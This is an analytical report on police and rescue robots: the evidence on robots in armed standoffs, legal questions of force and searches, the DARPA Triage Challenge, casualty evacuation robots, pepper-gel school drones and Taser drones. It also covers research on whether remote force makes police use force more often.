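In five months the team used the robot on one real mission, to watch a suspected bomb on a staircase. They never used it to negotiate and could not have, because it had no two-way audio. In their abstract, Lundberg and Christensen nevertheless call negotiation the most beneficial application. The two operators, interviewed for 45 minutes each, had suggested it only for an improved version of the robot. They did not think the robot made much difference to their own safety, and both rated night-vision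 goggles as more useful. Lundberg and Christensen acknowledge that two respondents from the same team are a weak basis for conclusions.

Their estimate that the whole unit might use a robot about 20 times a year also rests on that single mission. One use in five months is 2.4 a year, which becomes 24 after adjusting for the robot being available only about a tenth of the time. With only one event, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under one use a year to more than 130.

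Lundberg's thesis, *Assessment and Evaluation of Man-portable Robots for High-Risk Professions in Urban Settings*, has a more encouraging result from the army, where a similar robot let soldiers use their weapons less. But the soldiers were training to fight through buildings, while the Stockholm police expected robots to help mainly in negotiation and long surveillance.

In *Robotics for Law Enforcement*, Nguyen and Bott (2000), of a US Navy research centre, asked American police what they wanted from robots beyond bomb disposal. They emailed more than 200 agencies about an eight-week online survey and received 65 responses. The true response rate can't be calculated because some officers had found a link elsewhere. Thirty respondents were SWAT officers, only one was a negotiator, and 38 had no experience with robots.

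Of the 63 survey respondents who answered the question, 35 would have used a robot in at least 60 per cent of barricade incidents, but only 10 would have done so in hostage rescues. Most saw little use for robots in serving high-risk warrants, a job for which the ATF has since ordered robot dogs. The table gives the results for individual tasks, calculated from the survey's counts. Between 56 and 58 people answered for each task.

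| Task | Respondents who would give it to a robot at least 60% of the time |
|---|---|
| Delivering a phone, food or other small item | 68% |
| Talking through a speaker and microphone | 53% |
| Watching | 50% |
| Listening | 50% |
| Retrieving small objects | 36% |
| Delivering chemical agents | 23% |
| Opening doors | 19% |

These responses are good evidence of what a small, self-selected group of officers wanted in 2000, but they cannot show whether robots prevent shootings. Officers who had used robots on other jobs reported success rates of 50 to 95 per cent, but each respondent decided what counted as success.

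Later writers have overstated what these studies show. For example, McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, cites the Stockholm team as concluding that the robot was suitable for hostage negotiation. McClurg's experiment is better designed than either older study because it compared people who met a robot with people who did not. It had 150 male volunteers, about 30 per group, who each played a gunman in a virtual school for five minutes. In the groups that met robots, the robots were controlled by software and tried to distract the gunman.

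In a simulated school shooting, players shot an average of 35.2 victims when there was no robot. When robots rushed at the player using lights, a siren and smoke, the average fell by 46.6 per cent to 18.8. Smoke seems to have made most of the difference, since robots that rushed at players without any of these effects left the average at 32.1. The virtual robots had perfect sensors, and the players risked nothing. The result also provides little evidence about sieges, because a gunman walking through a school is a different problem from a man shut in a garage.

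Direct evidence on outcomes would require comparing real standoffs with and without robots, which is hard because police shootings are rare. Suppose police shoot someone in 5 per cent of standoffs and robots halve that rate. Researchers would need about 900 standoffs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. They would also have to account for how commanders choose when to send a robot, since they may favour the calmest cases or the worst. Until then, the case for robots in standoffs rests on sound reasoning about time and distance, and on individual incidents, which police departments tend to publicise when they go well.

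### When contact becomes force

A simple test treats a robot's action as force if an officer doing the same thing by hand would be using force. Operating from a distance changes the risk to the operator but not the effect on the suspect. US law is consistent with this test. In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that applying physical force to a person's body with intent to restrain is a seizure, even if the person gets away. The force in that case was gunfire, so the officers did not have to touch Torres themselves.

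A robot that pins a suspect to the floor is using force, even if it does so slowly. There appears to be no documented case of police doing this deliberately, and they should be very reluctant to start. A heavy bomb robot such as the F6-A could crush a man. An officer kneeling on someone can feel him struggle for breath, but a robot's operator sees only a camera picture, often from an angle that hides the man's chest. If the control link fails, the robot may stop on top of him, and officers would then have to run into the room they had been avoiding.

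A robot that releases gas is using force even though it never touches anyone, and the gas can harm everyone in the room, including hostages. Lundberg and Christensen report that in Sweden the police chief must approve tear gas, pepper spray and shock grenades used as distractions. That approval should still be required when a robot carries the gas. The Stockholm officers also worried that the suspect might capture the robot and its gas.

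They were more interested in a siren, which they hoped would face fewer restrictions because it was less violent than gas or shock grenades. In a mock hostage rescue, the man playing the hostage-taker still shot at the police while it was sounding. Noise meant to overwhelm a person should count as a low level of force.

A robot that strikes someone is the easiest case. How serious the force is depends on the robot's weight and speed and where the blow lands. A tap from a 377-gram drone is minor unless it hits an eye, while swinging a heavy metal arm at someone's head would be lethal force because it could kill. A collision caused by delayed video is an accident, but the police are still responsible for sending the robot so close.

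The Sacramento drone, which used a magnet to pull on a man's knife, is a borderline case of using force. It seems not to have touched the man, so any force on his hand was slight. The police dog's bite was a much more serious use of force.

Robots can also coerce people without touching them. Police officers told Nguyen and Bott that a robot could serve as a psychological weapon, a use that people seldom mentioned. Many American departments already require officers to report pointing a gun at someone, and they could reasonably require a similar report when officers use a robot to frighten someone.

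### A robot in the house is a search

Sending a camera into someone's home is a search, whether an officer or a drone carries it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that police had searched a house by scanning its walls with a thermal camera from the street, a much less obvious intrusion than flying a drone through the garage.

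Police need a warrant, consent or an emergency to enter a home. An arrest warrant allows them to enter the suspect's own home if they have reason to believe he is there, but under *Steagald v. United States* (1981) they generally need a separate search warrant to look for him in someone else's. An armed man threatening a hostage is an emergency, so officers don't need a warrant. If the man is alone, asleep and threatening nobody, an emergency is harder to show. A long siege also gives police time to apply for a warrant, though the federal appeals court that covers California held in *Fisher v. City of San Jose* (2009) that they don't have to get one during the siege if an emergency justified surrounding the house. In England, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 similarly allows officers to enter without a warrant to arrest someone for a serious offence or to save life.

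In the Sacramento case, whether deputies needed a warrant may depend on whose house it was. California law lets police search parolees and the homes they live in without one. Novosti reported that the house was the suspect's, while NBC Palm Springs reported only that deputies tracked him to "a home". If it was someone else's, deputies needed that person's consent, a warrant or an emergency, and the earlier sighting of a gun may have been enough to count as an emergency.

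The reason for entering also limits what police may search with the robot. If they send a drone to find a man, they may use it to check behind a sofa, but they have no reason to read the letters on a desk. Cameras and lidar record everything they pass, so police can study a stranger's bedroom long after the siege is over. A warrant for robot entry should limit how long police keep the recording and what else they may use it for.

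## Robots that find and evacuate casualties

While a gunman is still shooting, ambulance crews usually wait outside until police have secured at least part of the building. People can bleed to death in that time. At Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, the teacher Dave Sanders died in a classroom about three hours after one of the attackers shot him, although students had put a sign in the window to tell police that someone was bleeding to death. American police have since trained to go straight for the gunman. In some places medics now follow armed officers in, but the first officers inside generally have to walk past the wounded.

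Robots could find the wounded, judge who needs treatment first (triage), and move people to safety. In exercises, drones and robot dogs find people well, and software can estimate some injuries from a few metres away, but robots that move casualties still need somebody to load the patient, or a patient who can climb aboard. Reaching a casualty can also be harder than finding one. The sign at Columbine showed where Sanders was, but nobody reached him in time.

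### How a robot examines someone without touching him

The system with the best public record is RoboScout, which a University of Maryland team built from its own drones and three Spot robot dogs. Tucker (2026), writing for the university's news site, describes a trial in Virginia that summer with a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles and about two dozen victims. Two drones and the three dogs went in ten minutes before the medics, photographed the victims and mapped their positions. One dog carried software that could hold a simple conversation. Through its speaker, the dog told a victim to move her arms, and then that a medic would come soon.

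Coloured pins appeared on the medics' tablets, with red for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead. James Martin, one of the two medics, first saw a yellow pin with no picture, then a red one for someone with heavy bleeding and trouble breathing. He and his partner agreed who would go to which patient before they ran in. Martin thought the second patient he treated, a talking manikin with a groin wound, would not have survived a delay.

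To take a pulse, the dog stretches out its arm and points a high-resolution camera at the person's forehead and cheeks. Each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin very slightly. According to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), the software breaks those changes down into frequencies, one of which is the pulse. If the colour rises and falls 1.5 times a second, the pulse is 90 beats a minute. A 3D camera tracks the chest's movement to count breaths.

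The team's main software then combines these readings with data from the other cameras, the radar and the microphone. Derek Paley, the engineering professor who leads the team, told Herschbach (2026), in *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*, that the software uses past cases and live observations to estimate things no camera can see, including how urgently someone needs evacuation.

The team trained its software to recognise injuries using just over 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images, along with some synthetic ones, a small collection for such a varied subject. Joshua Gaus, the team's lead drone engineer, acknowledged in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that people are good at recognising unusual cases, while robots miss whatever their training data did not include.

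Armies can also put sensors on soldiers before they are hurt. *ATRACT* (2026) combines readings from wearable sensors with pictures from a drone, and keeps a person in charge of the result. But *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) points out that the injured person must already be wearing the device. Shoppers and schoolchildren won't be, so police would have to rely on cameras, radar and sound.

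### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, spent three years testing such systems in its Triage Challenge. The final ran from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. About 500 volunteers wore simulated injuries, and the organisers warmed the fake blood so that it would cool on the ground like real blood. According to TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, ground robots had to stay at least two metres from the casualties and drones at least six.

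Teams first took separate tests in locating casualties, sorting them by urgency, describing their injuries and measuring their vital signs. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) define an urgent casualty as someone who needs treatment within five minutes for life-threatening bleeding, or within ten minutes for a life-threatening breathing problem. The other categories are non-urgent and able to walk, non-urgent and unable to walk, and dead.

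The score for locating people rewards speed and penalises false alarms:

Score = 100 × sum of (L − 0.5 × K) ÷ (C × T)

Every five seconds, the scorers count the casualties found so far (L) and subtract half the number of false reports so far (K). They add up the results and divide by the number of casualties (C) times the number of five-second steps in the run (T). Negative totals count as zero. A casualty found three minutes into the 15-minute run therefore earns 80 per cent of the points available for that person, and a false report at the same moment cancels half of those points.

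A reported pulse counted as correct if it was within 5 beats a minute of the true figure, and a reported breathing rate if it was within 3 breaths a minute. Since actors cannot fake an abnormal pulse, the organisers used endurance athletes, whose resting pulse was about 40 beats a minute, and people pedalling exercise bikes. However, an athlete's slow pulse is healthy and does not come with the pale skin caused by blood loss.

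The best teams then worked alongside two medics in 25-minute scenarios. Only the robots could enter the scene for the first ten minutes. Once the medics could enter, the most seriously injured casualties began to deteriorate, and each had a fixed time after which treatment was too late. DARPA's *Systems Competition* gives the scoring weights for this stage.

| What the judges measured | Share of score |
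|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time | 20% |
| Fast and accurate location | 25% |
| Fast and accurate first sorting | 25% |
| Correct order of evacuation | 15% |
| Correct choice of people for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

A team got 15 extra points if its machines ran without manual control for at least 60 per cent of the time, the same number it got for treating three-quarters of the people who would otherwise have died. The scoring formula gave more weight to the machines' speed and accuracy than to lives saved, although DARPA describes the grand prize as going to the team that saved the most lives.

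RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize. The runner-up, DART, from the research organisation Battelle, used only drones. DART was best at locating casualties, sorting them and describing their injuries, while RoboScout had the most accurate vital signs. With RoboScout's help, medics found every casualty the organisers had placed, whereas two medics working without robots found about half.

This large difference is the best evidence so far that such robots help, but it is a difference in casualties found, not lives saved. Paley admitted that nothing worked on the first day, and the RoboScout team retrained its software overnight. The new version may have done well partly because it had been tuned to this site and these actors. Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, said the agency had "decisively proven" the value of teams of people and machines, but one week of simulations cannot establish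 that.

Neither DARPA's list of winners nor the accounts in Infobae and TecnoAndroid give an error rate for the final. The previous year's results show how unreliable the systems were from one scene to the next. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for 2025, DART came first with 728 points, 536 from one course and 192 from the other. RoboScout came second with 630. UAS-DTU, a self-funded team, scored 109 on DART's stronger course and 278 on its weaker one.

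The 2025 rules also rewarded guessing. A correct report on whether a casualty had severe bleeding earned four points and a wrong one lost two, so a coin toss would have gained a point on average. The penalty was the same for missing severe bleeding as for reporting it when there was none, although missing it is much worse for the patient.

A correct triage label can also go out of date. In the last round, RoboScout's team paused treatment five minutes before the end to recheck its priorities, and found three people who had seemed stable but were bleeding internally. DART's drones were very fast, but they assessed each person only once.

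### Moving the wounded

Carrying people is much harder than finding them. In May 2026 DARPA asked companies for small robots that could treat and move casualties. One of its four requirements was to drag an injured soldier ten metres onto a stretcher. Defense News' *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (2026) reports that a proposal needed to meet only two of the four. The other requirements included injecting medicines and forming a tourniquet from several linked robots. Companies could show the first results in a laboratory or on a manikin. DARPA would probably not fund research on the ten-metre drag if a robot that could do it reliably were already on sale.

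The robots that evacuate people are small, low vehicles. In Ukraine, attack drones have made it extremely dangerous to drive an ambulance or carry a stretcher near the front. In November 2025 Ukraine's First Separate Medical Battalion publicised the rescue of a wounded soldier who had been stuck for 33 days in Russian-held territory. After six failed attempts, a remotely operated vehicle called Maul brought him out in an armoured capsule. It travelled 64 kilometres in just under six hours, including 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel.

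The soldier survived the six hours because his condition was stable enough to wait, but that is far too long for someone with untreated arterial bleeding. One success in seven attempts may not be typical, since military units publicise the rescues that work. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. That total includes supply runs and combat as well as evacuation, so it is little help in estimating how often robots bring wounded people out alive.

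Russia's National Guard, which polices protests and fights terrorism at home, has also practised evacuating casualties with robots. The Russian outlet Daily Storm watched its engineers train near Moscow before another posting to the war in Ukraine. The engineers used robots to evacuate a simulated casualty. Their equipment includes the Kurier, a 290 kg machine that an operator can control from up to 10 kilometres away, but Daily Storm does not specify which robot did this, how far it moved the casualty or how long it took. A planned exercise also shows little about how a rescue would go under fire.

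### What carries over to a police operation

Triage maps could be useful to police at shootings, where medics often have to wait outside. During that wait, a drone could locate the wounded and send pictures, as RoboScout's did in its ten-minute head start. The map might also help a commander decide which corridor to clear first. But the robots' survey has to happen while officers enter, because delaying entry would give the gunman longer to shoot people.

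Other features could be dangerous with a gunman nearby. According to WTOP's *Can AI turn a robot dog into a first responder?* (2025), the Maryland dog can shout "Medic, medic!" when it finds a critical patient. That saves time at a car crash, but in a school shooting it could lead the gunman to a wounded child who is hiding or pretending to be dead. A police version should stay silent unless an operator turns on the speaker. The triage software could also put a wounded attacker on the map without marking him as a threat, so officers would still have to check each person for weapons.

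Robots can also lose satellite and radio signals. The teams in Texas reported most positions as latitude, longitude and floor, but satellite positioning often fails indoors. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) notes that jamming or underground terrain can cut off a robot's radio, and concludes that legged robots need to work without a person in the loop. That makes sense for walking and mapping. A robot that loses contact in a basement should be able to keep searching and bring back its findings, but that does not mean it should move a patient without anyone's approval.

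The distances are much shorter for police. A wounded person may be only 40 metres from safety, so range matters far less than doors, stairs and turns. A vehicle built for fields, like the Kurier, is too heavy for many staircases, while ordinary police robots are too weak to lift a casualty. The F6-A bomb-disposal robot can lift only 11 kg with its arm extended, so it could not pick up even a small child. It might pull a lightweight sled if the patient could roll onto it, and bomb squads could test this cheaply.

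A simple robot may be the most useful kind for someone bleeding from an arm or a leg. A small drone or a robot with a gripper could deliver a tourniquet, just as robots already carry phones to barricaded suspects, and a medic could explain over the speaker how to put it on. A tourniquet would not help with wounds to the chest or abdomen, and someone in the room would have to be able to use their hands to apply it.

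### How much the rescue software should decide

People object much less to a robot that drives itself to a wounded person than to one that decides whom to shoot. A rescue robot that goes to the wrong room wastes time, but its operator can redirect it. The case for letting software drive is strong, because one person could then supervise several robots. However, RoboScout's operators controlled their robots by hand for almost 40 per cent of each run.

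Triage is riskier. Suppose 30 people are hurt, six have life-threatening bleeding, and the software correctly identifies each of those six 90 per cent of the time. It then has a 47 per cent chance of missing at least one. If medics follow the map strictly, they will reach that person last. Wrongly marking someone as critical is also harmful, because it can take one of only two medics away from somebody who is dying.

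Without a map, medics may overlook half of the casualties. An imperfect map is better than none as long as medics use it to choose where to start, look at the pictures, and change their minds when they see the patient. The main danger is the black pins, which mark people the software has classed as dead. A medic short of time has good reason to skip them, so a mistake is unlikely to come to light. Software should be able to move a person up the list by itself, but only a human should be able to declare someone dead or leave someone out of the search because the software detected no pulse.

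A robot that handles patients raises the question of consent. A conscious adult can normally refuse treatment. Medics may treat an unconscious person without asking, since most people would want to live, and the same reasoning applies to dragging him away from gunfire. The difficult case is someone who is awake but cannot make the machine stop, perhaps because he is in shock, cannot speak, or speaks a language that the software doesn't understand. Jeremy Pamplin, the physician who runs the DARPA challenge, warns that moving a patient without knowing exactly what is wrong with him may also cause harm or even death.

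A human operator should see and hear the patient and approve each lift or drag. It is less clear what the robot should do if the control link then fails. A robot using force should stop when it loses contact, but one carrying a wounded person might leave them in the line of fire if it stopped, so it should continue to a safe place the operator chose in advance.

### When the rescue robot can also carry a weapon

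The same vehicle can evacuate the wounded and carry weapons. Russian forces have mounted grenade launchers on the Kurier and sent armed ones into an assault near Avdiivka in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes a technician describing DARPA's experimental vehicles as "super modular platforms" on which soldiers can mount machine guns, drones or rockets. Testers also suggest using them to deliver food. The DARPA vehicles move and detect targets by themselves, but a person has to approve any shot.

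Smaller robots are developing in the same direction. According to 24 Канал's *Від розвідки до вогню*, the US military has approved trials of CODiAQ, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics with interchangeable weapons, including a grenade launcher and a 12-gauge shotgun. The $6.5 million contract covers 14 robots and 28 weapon modules. One operator controls each robot, which can navigate terrain on its own.

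Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a vehicle can count as medical transport for a limited period if it does only medical work during that time. An army could therefore use the same robot to fight and to evacuate casualties on different days, provided that it removed the red cross before sending the robot to fight. The protocol doesn't govern police sieges, but the reason for the rule applies to them too. A wounded hostage who has seen a robot fire gas may hide from it when it returns with a stretcher. The suspect has more reason to fear the robot and may shoot at it.

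Police who use the same model of robot for force and for rescue should remove the weapon and its mount before a rescue, and an officer other than the operator should check that they are gone. Unloading the weapon is not enough, because the people in the building cannot see that it is empty. Painting armed and rescue robots different colours would help only if police never broke the convention. The cleanest solution is to keep rescue robots permanently unarmed. A department that owns only one robot would then have to buy a second to have an armed one, but it is likely to need a robot for search and rescue far more often than for force, so it should give up the weapon.

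## Less-lethal force delivered by drone or robot

Drones can already carry pepper gel, tear gas and noise devices, and one manufacturer has proposed adding Tasers. Supporters argue that a drone can confront someone police would otherwise have to shoot. Critics expect police to use such drones mostly in cases where they would not have fired a gun. The most ambitious project so far is in American schools, where a Texas company is installing drones to fight gunmen before police arrive.

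### From the panic button to the pilots

Mithril Defense, of Austin, sells its school drones under the name Campus Guardian Angel. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, was inspired partly by Ukraine's small attack drones and partly by the 2022 massacre in Uvalde, Texas. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a gunman there killed 19 pupils and two teachers while police waited over an hour to enter the classroom. Marston told Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026) that most mass shootings end within two minutes and that the usual response time is three to eight minutes.

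A teacher raises the alarm with a panic button or phone app. The alert reaches a control room in Austin, where staff can use the school's own cameras to check that the threat is real before they launch the drones, Marston told DRONELIFE. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a team in which one person tracks the gunman, another picks the best camera views, and liaisons talk to teachers and police. A tactical commander, typically with hostage-rescue experience, directs the pilots. The pilots, several of whom come from professional drone racing, navigate with a 3D model of the school.

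The school drones are kept in charging boxes near the ceiling. Each weighs 4 to 6 pounds (about 2 to 3 kg) and can fly through hallways at up to 50 miles an hour, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026). Pilots first order the gunman over a loudspeaker to drop his weapon. If he refuses, they use sirens, pepper rounds and flash-bang grenades, and finally ram him with a drone, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The drones can ram at up to 60 miles an hour. More recent accounts mention strobe lights and pepper gel but not grenades.

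Marston's targets are to respond within 5 seconds, reach the gunman within 15 and incapacitate him, or at least badly hamper him, within 60. Deciding what is happening is probably harder than covering the distance, since even at 30 miles an hour a drone travels about 130 metres in the ten seconds between the first two targets. Somebody in Austin has five seconds to judge whether the alert is real, and the team then has ten more to find one person in a school of 1,700 pupils and be sure he is the attacker. In *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026), school-safety consultant Michael Dorn says that several teachers often press their buttons at once, so the attacker may have moved on before anyone works out where he was.

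Company leaders describe the lights, noise and pepper as non-lethal, which is roughly fair, but ramming is harder to describe that way. A six-pound drone at 60 miles an hour carries about 980 joules, roughly eight times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90. The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026) shows one knocking over a boxing dummy. A blow like that to the head could kill, and some of the drones carry a metal spike for breaking windows. Police could lawfully shoot a man who is shooting children, so the risk of killing matters mainly if the pilot hits someone else.

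### Who gives permission

Mithril Defense will ask police for permission to use force but will not wait for an answer in an emergency, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*. Eleven months earlier, the Washington Times had reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorise force. In between, DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that pilots would defer to police in most cases but reserved the right to act independently. Either the company loosened its rule or the Washington Times account was wrong.

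A school shooting is always an emergency, so the exception for emergencies covers nearly every case in which anyone would use the drones. In practice, a private company's commander in Texas will usually decide whether to hit someone in a Florida hallway. There is a good argument for not waiting for police permission, since the system exists to cover the minutes before police arrive and an officer running towards gunfire may be unable to answer. American law also generally lets private people use force to protect others from imminent death, so the pilots may not need permission at all.

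That commander could pick the wrong person. Chris Curran, who studies school policy at the University of Florida, and the security consultant Kenneth Trump raised this risk with Straight Arrow. Marston answers that people fly all the drones and that the commander has at least ten years' experience of hostage rescue. Human pilots keep the drones outside the definitions of an autonomous weapon, but even an experienced commander can misjudge a scene from a poor picture. The pilots watch the school on video from more than 1,000 miles away, and any delay makes a moving scene harder to judge. A plain-clothes deputy with a drawn gun could look like the attacker, and so could a pupil who had just wrestled away the attacker's rifle.

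In Yona's *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, the unanswered legal question is who would be liable if a drone struck a pupil. The Washington Times reported that the company's insurance covers up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a flash grenade or pepper round. The article did not mention injuries from ramming.

### Which schools have working drones

Roebuck reported that Deltona High School in Florida had a live system by October 2026, while the systems at five or more other schools were not yet operational. The company had been more optimistic. In March 2026 the Texas Tribune reported that systems in three Florida schools should be live by the end of that month. In August, WBAP's *Austin Company Deploys School Safety Drones In Three States* (2026) relayed the company's claim that its drones were already protecting schools in three states.

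The other two Florida schools are Godby High in Leon County and Boyd Anderson High in Broward County. Five Georgia high schools are also due to get drones, paid for by the state. John Adams Academy, a Colorado charter school that is paying for its own, has held a demonstration (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Deltona has 13 boxes of three drones in places such as the auditorium, cafeteria and gym. A company employee told Tampa Bay 28 that the initial aim was not to protect the entire school, so an attack could begin far from the nearest box.

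Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting. The company has given about 25 demonstrations and trained with police, including in a joint exercise with the FBI, according to KERA News' *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school shootings* (2026). In Deltona in May, three drones circled a plastic dummy, which could not shoot back, run or shut doors, until an officer tackled it.

The drones cannot open closed doors, which is a serious weakness. If the gunman shuts himself in, the pilots can only guard the area or try to break a window, which will not work if the window has ballistic film. In Uvalde the gunman was in a classroom with his victims. But he had crashed his truck near the school about five minutes before he went inside, so a drone might have met him on the way. That would have required a prompt alert and a drone near the right entrance.

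The pilot programmes are unlikely to show whether the drones stop gunmen. Blad cites a count of 13 American school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 by late May, a rate of about 34 a year. The United States has roughly 130,000 schools. At the average risk, the nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado would together have one shooting about every 400 years. Even at ten times the average risk, they would have one about every 40 years.

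False alarms will be much more common than real shootings. If each school sent one mistaken alert a year, the pilots would face nearly 4,000 for every shooting. Recognising false alarms would therefore be their main job, and schools can measure how well they do it. Curran hopes to collect the views of teachers and pupils as the drones are installed. Schools should also record every alert, every launch and every time a pilot followed the wrong person.

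### The simulated gunman

The best controlled evidence comes from McClurg's virtual-reality experiment, in which volunteers played a gunman. The most successful of four robot designs rushed at them with lights, a siren and smoke, and nearly halved the number of victims. That design differs from the school drones in important ways.

The volunteers were university students and staff, aged 23.5 on average. The virtual school was a copy of Columbine High School, and its simulated pupils hid or fled when they noticed the shooting. Each of the school's two floors had one wheeled robot, which tracked the gunman through simulated security cameras. Robots on the aggressive setting predicted where he would be five seconds later and drove there at up to 1.3 times his walking speed. Those on the passive setting followed him from five metres away. Of the 172 participants, 22 did not produce usable data,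 seven of them because of emotional discomfort.

| What the player faced (30 people in each group) | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Robot rushing at him | 32.1 |
| Robot rushing at him with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Robot following him with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Robot rushing at him with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The school drones use strobes and sirens, and nothing in their published descriptions suggests they carry smoke, the most effective distraction in the experiment. Robots with only lights and a siren were associated with 17 per cent fewer victims than no robot, but a standard test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Pepper gel might stop a gunman more effectively than smoke if it hit him in the face, but the experiment did not test it.

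The overall result for robots is also weaker than the headline figure. The four robot groups together averaged 25.5 per cent fewer victims than the group without a robot, but when McClurg adjusted for the number of comparisons, the p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The result for smoke-carrying robots that rushed at the player remains statistically significant after the same adjustment. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 to 24 fewer victims. However, the group without a robot came from an earlier study, so differences between the two rounds of testing may account for part of the gap.

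McClurg cites earlier work in which volunteers fired about as often and as accurately as real school shooters and hit a similar number of people. That supports the realism of the simulation when no robots are involved, but it does not show that a real gunman would react to a siren as a student in a headset did. He might ignore the siren or shoot the robot. He might also surrender or kill himself when first confronted, which volunteers trying to maximise their scores had no reason to do. The experiment also did not measure whether smoke kept pupils from finding the exits.

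McClurg imagines software steering cleaning robots already in the building to take on the role when an alarm sounds. The company's 15-second target also creates pressure to use software control. One anonymous commenter quoted in Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?* preferred AI control because it could be faster and more precise than a remote pilot. If the AI also chose the target, the drones would be autonomous weapons, at least by the Red Cross definition.

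### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser, announced a similar plan on June 2, 2022, nine days after the Uvalde shooting. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted to develop remotely operated Taser drones and station them in schools and other public places. Axon's outside AI ethics board had already voted 8 to 4 against a much narrower trial. In that trial, a few police departments would have used Taser drones only where the drone might save an officer from firing a gun.

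Smith paused the project within days, but nine board members still resigned. They objected that Axon had bypassed them, and they opposed the live camera surveillance the school plan would have needed. One of the nine was Barry Friedman, the law professor who co-wrote the survey of police robots with Isaacs and Heydari.

Axon does not appear to have publicly revived the Taser drone in 2025 or 2026, but it has expanded its drone business. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, the maker of the Typhon noise device, so it already owns a company whose drones can use force. In 2024 it partnered with the drone maker Skydio to supply camera drones that answer emergency calls. Smith called the 2022 decision a pause, so Axon could return to the Taser drone.

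The debate over the ethics of Taser drones tended to obscure a practical problem. A Taser's shock normally lasts five seconds, which gives officers time to handcuff the person, but a drone cannot handcuff anyone. When the shock ends, the person can pick up his gun again, and the pilot has to decide whether to keep shocking him until officers arrive, even though long or repeated shocks are more dangerous. The weapon therefore makes much more sense when officers are just outside the door than when the nearest one is several minutes away. According to Yona, Tasers and pellet guns also reportedly came up in discussions about the Campus Guardian Angel drones, but a school refused to allow them because they might hit the wrong person.

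### Tear gas from the air

Outside the United States, police have used drones to drop tear gas on crowds. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped it on farmers who had gathered at the Shambhu border crossing to march on Delhi. Officials in neighbouring Punjab complained that the drones had flown into their state. Some protesters flew kites to try to bring the drones down. Israeli forces had used tear gas drones against Palestinian protesters at the Gaza boundary in 2018.

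In the Indian case, at least, police were also firing gas from launchers on the ground, so using drones had little to do with replacing gunfire. Drones may be safer in one way, because a gas cartridge that an officer fires straight into a crowd can fracture a skull. But a canister falling from a height can also injure people, and a drone can reach people far behind the front line who have no quick way out. Some of them may not have heard an order to leave.

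Some American police have ruled out using drones to deliver less-lethal force. Washington, D.C., police drones will not carry any weapons, including less-lethal ones, according to the Metropolitan Police Department's *Frequently Asked Questions About MPD's Drones Policy*. Some states also restrict weapons on police drones by law.

### Whether distance makes force more frequent

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, told Straight Arrow that police would probably overuse armed drones as they have overused Tasers. His argument depends on four claims:

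1. Force from a distance costs the user less, mainly because he cannot be hurt.
2. People use force more often when it costs them less.
3. Some of the extra force will fall on people whom officers would otherwise have talked to, waited for or left alone.
4. The extra force does more harm than the drones prevent by replacing guns.

Few people would dispute that distance lowers the risk to the user, which is the product's main selling point. Marston says a "lump of plastic" can take risks that people cannot. Remote force can also be cheap. Marguerite Roza, an education finance professor at Georgetown University, estimated for the Washington Times that the school drones cost about $20 per pupil a year, against $220 for a full-time security officer. A drone also records what its pilot does, and an officer who expects a supervisor to watch the video may be more careful than one who hits somebody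 unobserved in an alley.

Tasers are the best test of whether police use force more often when it is easier to use. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which City of London Police officers carried Tasers on some shifts and not on others. Officers used force 48 per cent more often on the Taser shifts, although they rarely fired the weapon, and assaults on officers also rose. Ariel and colleagues favour the explanation that the sight of a weapon makes both sides more aggressive. That would not apply to a drone hidden in a ceiling box, but it might apply to one hovering over a protest.

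There is also evidence that police widen the rules once they have a new weapon. When British forces first tried Tasers in 2003, only firearms officers could use them, in operations where guns were already authorised. The government later extended Tasers to officers without guns. Police in England and Wales drew or used Tasers about 32,000 times in the year to March 2020, usually without firing. They fire guns at people only a handful of times a year, so the great majority of those Taser uses cannot have replaced gunfire. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Bryan v. MacPherson* (2009) that a California officer had used excessive force when he used a Taser on an unarmed motorist stopped for not wearing a seat belt.

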